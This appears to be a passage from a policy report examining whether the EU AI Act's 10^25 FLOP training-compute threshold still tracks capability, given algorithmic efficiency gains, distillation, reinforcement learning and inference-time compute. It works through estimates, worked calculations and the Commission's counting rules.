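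The results for single score levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, which shows how much a few unusual models can affect them. At one level, xAI's Grok-3 came first and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less compute, although training had not become that much more efficient in a week. Newer models also tend to be better prepared for the benchmarks, and some do more computation while answering. After allowing for other evidence, Scher estimates a rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A critic who called the method unreliable still forecast a similar rate, a 13-fold fall in the year to September 2026.

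Epoch AI's article gives a best guess that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Ho warns that this might change from day to day.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of achieving a given benchmark result fell five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. This is only a rough check on estimates of training efficiency gains, because it measures the cost of using a model rather than training it, but it gives some reason to doubt the highest ones.

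### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared old and new methods directly by training models of up to 29 million parameters with both. Most of the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

The large exception was the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. Its advantage over the LSTM, an older design, grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, the advantage becomes 352-fold if developers divide compute between model size and data as they did in 2020. A better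 division, worked out in 2022, multiplies the gain by a further 3.7. Together, the transformer and the better division make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, on a logarithmic scale.

One estimate puts the total gain in algorithmic efficiency at 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. For a training run of only 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period might have been just 20-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that, with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every 8.

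The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 352-fold figure depends on a trend continuing across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues' analysis also stops at 2023, and they did not test better data themselves.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data directly by combining public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the six years, better data alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes alone by a factor of 3.7. Changing both cut it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year. This reduction is well below the other estimates, partly because the experiments excluded post-training and synthetic data (text written by AI models), and partly because some improvements only help in larger runs.

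Patel and Han point out that many model improvements made very large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, rather than saving compute. Careful data selection may also matter less for large models, which can learn from lower-quality text without wasting as much of their capacity. So at 10^25 FLOP, better recipes may help more than they did in these experiments, and better data may help less.

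If the largest efficiency gains require a lot of compute, a company with little compute cannot reach the frontier just by waiting for better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until the developer has enough compute to use it. Training compute would then remain a good sign of which developers are at the frontier, even if their methods quickly became more efficient.

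### What 10^25 FLOP of ability costs three years later

Suppose that a developer needed 10^25 FLOP to reach some level of ability at the end of 2023, and that the compute required falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, the developer needs:

10^25 / r^t

If the compute needed falls threefold each year, it will be about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2026. The table shows how much this figure changes under the other central estimates.

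| Estimate | Fall per year | Compute needed at the end of 2026 (FLOP) | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 2.6 × 10^24 | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^22 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^22 | 1 year |
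| Scher | 20-fold | 1.3 × 10^21 | 0.8 years |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about 2,000. At the two slowest rates, a threshold lowered to keep matching late-2023 capability would still be above 10^24 FLOP, the figure Philipp Hacker proposed. At rates of sixfold or more, it would already be below 10^23 FLOP, the level the guidelines use to identify a general-purpose model.

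The bottom rows are hard to believe as descriptions of general ability. Training a model with a billion parameters on 210 billion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, and such a small model is very unlikely to do everything a 10^25 FLOP model could do in 2023. The fastest rates come from short periods just after a model set a record, when rivals could copy what had worked. Scher applies the 20-fold figure only to the previous couple of years and the next year. Gains that depend on scale should also shrink as training runs get smaller.

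The slow rates have the opposite defect, because they leave out much of what developers have done since 2023. A threefold to tenfold fall each year is a reasonable working range for models that follow the leaders, but it would be irresponsible to put a single number from that range into a formula that automatically lowers the threshold.

### How distillation passes on ability

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Ordinary text shows the student only which word came next. A teacher can also supply the probability it gave to every other word, or a step-by-step solution to a problem. The student learns more from each example and doesn't have to learn from scratch what the teacher learned with much more compute.

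DistilBERT, an early distilled model from 2019, kept 97% of the measured ability of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters. According to Epoch AI, training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that reasoning could be passed on in the same way. It trained existing open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model, R1. A 32-billion-parameter model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, instead of on these examples, scored 47%.

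The extra training was tiny. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens (an assumption for illustration), one pass through them would take:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

By the usual formula, the Qwen model's original training took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so this added roughly 0.02%. A regulator looking only at compute would hardly have noticed the change.

Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 technical report compared two ways of improving the same 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and learns from its successes, took 17,920 hours of chip time and resulted in a score of 67.6% on the AIME 2024 maths test. Distillation from a larger model took 1,800 hours and resulted in a score of 74.4%.

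Scher calculates that Qwen3-30B-A3B, another model in that family, surpassed Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months after the older model's release, using roughly a tenth of the training compute (7.8 × 10^23 FLOP). At that rate, the training compute needed for a given level of ability would fall 40-fold in a year. The newer model reasons at length before answering, which makes it more expensive to run. This does not explain the whole gain, because the two models were already very close in ability before post-training.

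Good results on one test may not extend to others. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after training on synthetic data, using about 2% of its original compute. They add that small models still seem less flexible than larger ones across subjects. A distilled model's mathematics score is therefore weak evidence that it would be equally good at planning a cyberattack.

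Distillation also complicates the efficiency estimates. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found that the compute major developers needed to reach a low score on the MMLU-Pro benchmark fell 50-fold in about two years. The comparison runs from Google's Flan-UL2, at about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at about 2.5 × 10^21. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and distilling the original into what remained. That original had learned from 8 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than Flan-UL2 used. The 50-fold saving was available to a company that already had the larger model, but not to one starting from nothing. (Whether EU law counts a teacher's compute towards the student's total is a separate question.)

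Developers sometimes spend more compute than a given ability requires, training a small model for much longer because it will be cheaper to run once millions of people use it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can make a model about 10 times cheaper to use. Two equally capable models could therefore be on opposite sides of the threshold because their developers expected different numbers of customers.

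### The frontier and the models that follow

Distillation helps followers much more than leaders. Epoch AI's article explains that a developer whose largest model used 10^25 FLOP can distil it into a cheaper model, but cannot use distillation to reach abilities that no model yet has, because someone must first build a teacher model that has them. Leaders can still benefit, since a company can distil an expensive unreleased model into the product it sells. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3, a leading model when it came out, was partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

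Mertens and colleagues made the most direct attempt to study frontier models separately from the rest, comparing 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. Among models in general, compute explains only about a third of the differences in scores. After they adjusted for release date, they found that some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

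The frontier result is less secure because it relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, some 60 times Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 × 10^25. With the higher estimate, the growth in compute since Llama 2 70B accounts for more than the entire improvement in score. With Epoch AI's estimate, it would account for about 60%, assuming the same relationship between compute and scores. Mertens and colleagues still found that compute was the main driver when they excluded the most uncertain estimates, but this also removed several of the leading models.

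Their data exclude reasoning models and end in early 2025. Since then, better methods seem to account for more of the progress at the frontier too. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the following year without much growth in training compute, and the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP are further evidence of this shift. Compute was probably a good guide to the frontier until 2024 and is a weaker one now.

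Leading companies can keep their best methods and data secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that this could considerably slow the companies behind them, but that those companies would keep catching up in the long run as long as some progress is shared across the field. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, an ability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP would become available at 10^25 after one year, compared with about two years if it improved threefold.

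### Why the same evidence supports opposite proposals

If the threshold is meant to mark a fixed level of danger, these figures are a reason to lower it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that the threshold has to come down if a developer can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it.

People who want the threshold to mark the frontier can accept the same figures and still argue for raising it. Erben and colleagues observe that developers have tended to use efficiency gains to build more capable models rather than to spend less. Suppose that the largest training run uses 10^26 FLOP, that it grows fourfold in a year, and that all developers' methods become three times as efficient. A new 10^25 FLOP model then matches one that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year earlier, while the new largest model, at 4 × 10^26 FLOP,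 matches one that would have taken 1.2 × 10^27. The smaller model has improved, but its effective compute is now a fortieth of the largest model's, down from a tenth.

That last figure doesn't depend on the efficiency rate. With a tenfold gain instead of a threefold one, the smaller model would still end up at a fortieth, because shared progress helps both models equally. To keep a frontier threshold at the frontier, regulators therefore need to know how fast the largest training runs are growing, not how fast efficiency is improving on average. If the largest runs stop growing, there is no longer a case for raising the threshold regularly, however quickly methods improve.

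Uneven progress in algorithmic efficiency among developers damages a frontier threshold, because compute then ranks their models wrongly. Efficiency differences of 41- and 61-fold among models of the same period are large enough to outweigh the tenfold gap between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Such differences are less typical of the frontier, where most developers are highly skilled, but the Claude models suggest that they occur there too.

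The argument for abandoning compute concerns the longer term. *The Closing Window* warns that compute-based governance would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. A chip that performed 10^14 useful operations a second would complete about 3 × 10^21 in a year. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold every year, a year-long run on that chip would be enough by 2031 to reproduce the ability that took 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023. If it fell tenfold every year, the date would be mid-2027. Both dates are probably too early, because efficiency gains that depend on scale would be lost on such a small run. They also concern the abilities of the leading models of 2023, not today's.

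## How reinforcement learning and inference-time compute affect the count

Better algorithms and distillation change how much ability a developer gets from each operation. Which operations the law counts also matters, because developers now use computation for activities that were minor when legislators chose 10^25 FLOP in 2023.

### Pre-training, reinforcement learning and use

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of tokens, which takes about 6 operations per active parameter per token.

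Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model writes answers to problems, an automatic checker or another model scores them, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Writing an answer takes 2 operations per active parameter per token, and learning from it takes another 6. If the developer trains on only one answer in ten, writing takes 20 operations for every 6 used in learning.

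Reinforcement learning can use far more compute to generate practice data than to learn from it. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system trained by playing the board game Go against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each practice move and only 10^11 to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues. A rule that counted only the compute used to update the model's parameters would have missed more than 99% of that total.

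Running the finished model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. With 60 billion active parameters, a 500-token answer takes about 6 × 10^13 FLOP, and 50,000 tokens of reasoning take a hundred times as much.

### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

Most developers do not disclose how they divide training compute among stages. In 2025, Erben and colleagues knew of only one reasoning-model developer, DeepSeek, that had shared details. They report that DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's training compute on post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so post-training would have taken about 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

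Llama 3.1 405B was released six months before R1. Its supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, took an estimated 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the pre-training total. The estimate relies on a guess about the number of examples in each training step.

Small models may need much less compute for reinforcement learning. Alibaba's reinforcement learning for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took 17,920 chip-hours. If the chips were Nvidia H100s running at half their rated speed, that was about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 2% of the 1.7 × 10^24 needed to pre-train the model on 36 trillion tokens.

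These figures are from 2024 and 2025, and post-training's share of compute may well have risen since. At R1's share, a developer reaches the threshold with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training. If half of the compute went to post-training, 5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training would be enough.

Including reinforcement learning in the total does not fully solve the problem, because an operation used for it can add more ability than one used for pre-training. Erben and colleagues note that R1's post-training improved its reasoning out of proportion to the compute it used, although they caution against generalising from one model. A developer could move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning and get a model that reasons much better with the same total.

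### What the Commission counts

Recital 111 includes in the total the compute used for activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

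| Activity | In the total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other updates to the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or reuses | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
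| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |

The general rule covers reinforcement learning, although the Commission does not list it by name, because the learning step updates the parameters and the answers the model generates for practice are synthetic data that the developer normally keeps private. The exception for reward models covers only their training, so a cautious provider would count the compute used to run them.

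The exception for teacher models is just as narrow. The provider can leave out the compute used to train the teacher, but must count the compute the teacher uses to generate private examples for the student. Distillation therefore appears to take very little compute in the official total.

### One model on both sides of the threshold

A developer pre-trains a hypothetical language model with 60 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Some of that text came from the developer's larger model, which has 200 billion active parameters. The larger model generated 2 trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best 500 billion. During reinforcement learning, the smaller model generates 5 trillion tokens of answers, an automatic checker scores them, and the model trains on all of them.

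| Item | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × (60 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Writing practice answers | 2 × (60 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) | 0.6 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Learning from them | 6 × (60 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) | 1.8 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Generating synthetic text | 2 × (200 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) | 0.8 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 |

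The model is just over the threshold, so the presumption applies. If the developer had to count only the text it kept, the total would be 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. If it published all the synthetic text, the total would fall to 9.6 × 10^24. If the Commission also counted the larger model's own training on, say, 20 trillion tokens, the total would be 3.4 × 10^25, although the model's abilities are the same in every case.

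Measurement error also matters this close to the threshold. The European Commission accepts any estimation method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used up to 1.25 × 10^25.

Providers have to estimate their training compute before the large pre-training run begins and keep monitoring it afterwards. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because a developer can extend it as long as results keep improving. If the hypothetical developer published its synthetic text and then doubled the reinforcement learning, its total would rise from 9.6 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, and it would have to notify the Commission.

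This can happen even after release, because the Commission treats a provider's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle. Even if Recital 111 covers only work done before deployment, as a provider might argue, the extra training for an update would probably still count, because the provider does it before deploying the updated version.

### The objection to counting synthetic data

Developers have practical reasons to object to counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would leave out general-purpose synthetic data, because a developer can store it and use it to train many different models, just as it can with text written by people. It is also hard to tell from a data set which parts a model wrote, or which model wrote them.

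Discarded samples also complicate the count. One developer might generate 10 answers to get a good one and another might generate 100, so the same training example could take very different amounts of compute to produce. UltraFeedback, a public data set of model answers, drew on 17 models, many of them from companies that had not disclosed their compute.

The Commission could not simply adopt this view, because Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation. Its compromise removes some of the difficulty, since providers do not have to trace the compute behind public data sets such as UltraFeedback, and a company that generates text with its own model knows how many tokens it produced. The rule is harder to apply when a company buys text from a rival that keeps its model's size secret.

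The exemption for public data also gives a developer near the threshold a reason to publish its synthetic text. Few developers would give away a valuable data set just to avoid the extra duties, but a company that planned to publish anyway would have a lower compute total. Two identical models could have different official totals because one developer published its data and the other did not.

### Modifying another company's model

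The final guidelines largely prevent the outcome feared in the industry submission, in which a small modification makes a company the provider of a systemic-risk model. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below that level. A company that exceeds it has to document only its own changes and new training data.

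A company that modifies a systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original's training compute also takes on the heavier duties. If the original is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the company has to add the original's training compute to its own. For example, if the original took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the modification took 3 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies.

The larger the original model, the more compute a company can use to modify it without normally becoming a provider. For Llama 3.1 405B, the limit is a third of the model's training compute, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the 10^25 FLOP threshold itself.

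The one-third criterion also fits reinforcement learning poorly. The European Commission chose one third because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly. Yet the post-training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 used about a quarter of V3's compute, so an outside company doing the same work would have fallen below the criterion. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat such a company as a provider, but the company could not easily predict that.

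A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute must instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a case where this could matter. The information company Thomson Reuters took Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-397B, which has 17 billion active parameters, and trained it further for legal, tax and other professional work. The final run lasted three weeks on at most 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips. If each chip completed 10^15 useful operations a second, the run took up to:

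368 × (1.8 × 10^6 seconds) × 10^15 ≈ 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP

If Alibaba trained the original on 36 trillion tokens, as it did the earlier Qwen3 models, the original took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The modification would be 18% of that, which is below the one-third limit. If Thomson Reuters could not estimate the original's compute, the same modification would be 20 times the fallback limit. Either way, the combined total would be about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the systemic-risk threshold.

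### When longer reasoning can replace training

These totals exclude the compute a model uses after release. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, calls existing compute thresholds "silent on inference" and describes four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model or spend more compute when the model answers. The last is the only one that needs no extra training compute, and the Commission's rules at least partly count the other three.

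A model can use additional compute at this stage by reasoning for longer, by trying many answers and choosing the best, or by exploring a tree of possible steps. Trying many answers works best when somebody can check them cheaply. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try would succeed within 14 tries about half the time, and within 60 tries 95% of the time. Repeated tries work well for programming tasks with automatic tests and for proofs a computer can verify. They also suit some cyberattacks, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked. They help much less with a legal opinion or a biology experiment, where checking each answer may take an expert hours or a laboratory weeks. They don't help with problems the model can never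 solve.

Returns to inference-time compute usually diminish. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it reported that the model solved 74% of the problems in the AIME mathematics competition with one answer per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using a scoring model to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%.

The training compute this saves is harder to estimate. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 in a model that uses enough compute at inference. This hundredfold saving is an illustration rather than a measured result. The tenfold saving between Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B is more concrete, but longer reasoning explains only part of it.

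Whether longer reasoning saves compute overall also depends on how often people use the model. Suppose a developer saves 9 × 10^25 FLOP by training a smaller model, which then needs an extra 10^16 FLOP for each answer. After 9 billion answers, the extra inference has used up the saving. A popular chatbot could reach that number quickly, so its developer may prefer to train a larger model. An attacker who needs only a few thousand excellent answers would gain a great deal from the smaller one. Longer reasoning therefore weakens a threshold more when its purpose is to prevent rare, severe misuse than when its purpose is to identify popular products.

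### Whether growth in training compute still drives progress

In 2025, Erben and colleagues saw "no signs" that developers were replacing larger training runs with low-compute post-training of existing models, and cited the growth in training compute between 2018 and 2024.

Growth in training compute already seems to be slowing. The compute used in the largest known training run seems to have less than doubled between July 2025 and October 2026, whereas fourfold annual growth would have multiplied it by more than five. Developers may have kept larger runs secret, but the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP also suggest that frontier performance depends less on training compute than it did.

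Thomson is an example of the pattern that worried Erben and colleagues. Chen and colleagues say its final training run cost less than $450,000. Thomson averaged 78.5% on their collection of tests, compared with 73.0% for the original Qwen model and 79.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They say this result makes up for as much as seven months of progress by the best-funded companies.

That is too broad as a description of general ability. Their tests lean heavily towards the legal and other professional work they trained the model for. The model's coding score fell from 43.9% to 39.9%, while Opus 4.8 scored 57.4%. They also estimate that the whole project cost about $40 million, most of it for reusable research and experiments, which the Commission's count largely leaves out.

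Cheap post-training can bring an existing model close to the leading models in chosen fields, but someone still has to pay to train a strong base model. A training-compute threshold therefore remains useful for finding the companies that build base models, though it is becoming less useful for finding everyone who can turn one into a leading product.

### How a revision could deal with inference

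The simplest option is to keep excluding inference compute from the count. Erben and colleagues favour this because they see longer reasoning as something downstream companies add, while the threshold targets the model's developer. The division is less clear in practice, since OpenAI and Anthropic run their own chatbots and decide how long their models reason by default. A stronger reason for excluding inference is that nobody knows before training how much people will use the model.

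Adding all the computation from use to the training total would be a mistake, because nearly every popular model would soon cross the threshold, including weak ones, while a powerful model with few users might stay below it. If the hypothetical 60-billion-parameter model processed a trillion tokens a day, for example, it would use another 10^25 FLOP about every 83 days.

The Commission could instead lower the training threshold to account for longer reasoning. If longer reasoning reliably made models as capable as those trained with ten times the compute, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover the capabilities that 10^25 used to. But the gain depends on the task, and the lower threshold would also cover models that are poor at reasoning. If the aim is to identify frontier models, there is little reason to lower the threshold, because leading developers also use these methods and their models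 stay ahead.

An indicator of performance at different levels of inference compute would address the problem more directly. Testers could give a model 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens for each problem and record how quickly its score rises as the token limit increases. The Commission could specify such a test by delegated act as evidence of high-impact capabilities and keep the training threshold as a first filter. Ansari similarly wants to keep training compute as an initial screen and add measures that apply while a model is in use.

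It is difficult to choose how much compute a model should be tested with. Users of many reasoning models can set how much reasoning the model does, and the provider can change the default or the maximum at any time. Someone who downloads an open model can run it for as long as they can afford, connect it to tools, or have several copies work together. A model could therefore exceed a cut-off months after release without any change to its parameters.

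For models offered online, the Commission could require tests at the highest setting the provider sells, and new tests whenever the provider raises it. For open models, it would have to choose a standard budget that reflects what a serious user could afford, and increase it as chips become cheaper. Testing at large budgets is expensive. A benchmark that costs $1,000 to run with short answers could cost about $100,000 if the model wrote a hundred times as many tokens.

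Regulators could try to monitor heavy use instead. Ansari assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that 15 have a technical basis already in commercial use. Cloud companies could, for example, identify customers who buy unusually large amounts of computation. But they would have to pick these customers out of huge numbers of small automated requests, and examining individual requests would intrude on users' privacy. None of the 20 methods is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and methods that rely on a cloud company become ineffective when people run open models on their own hardware.
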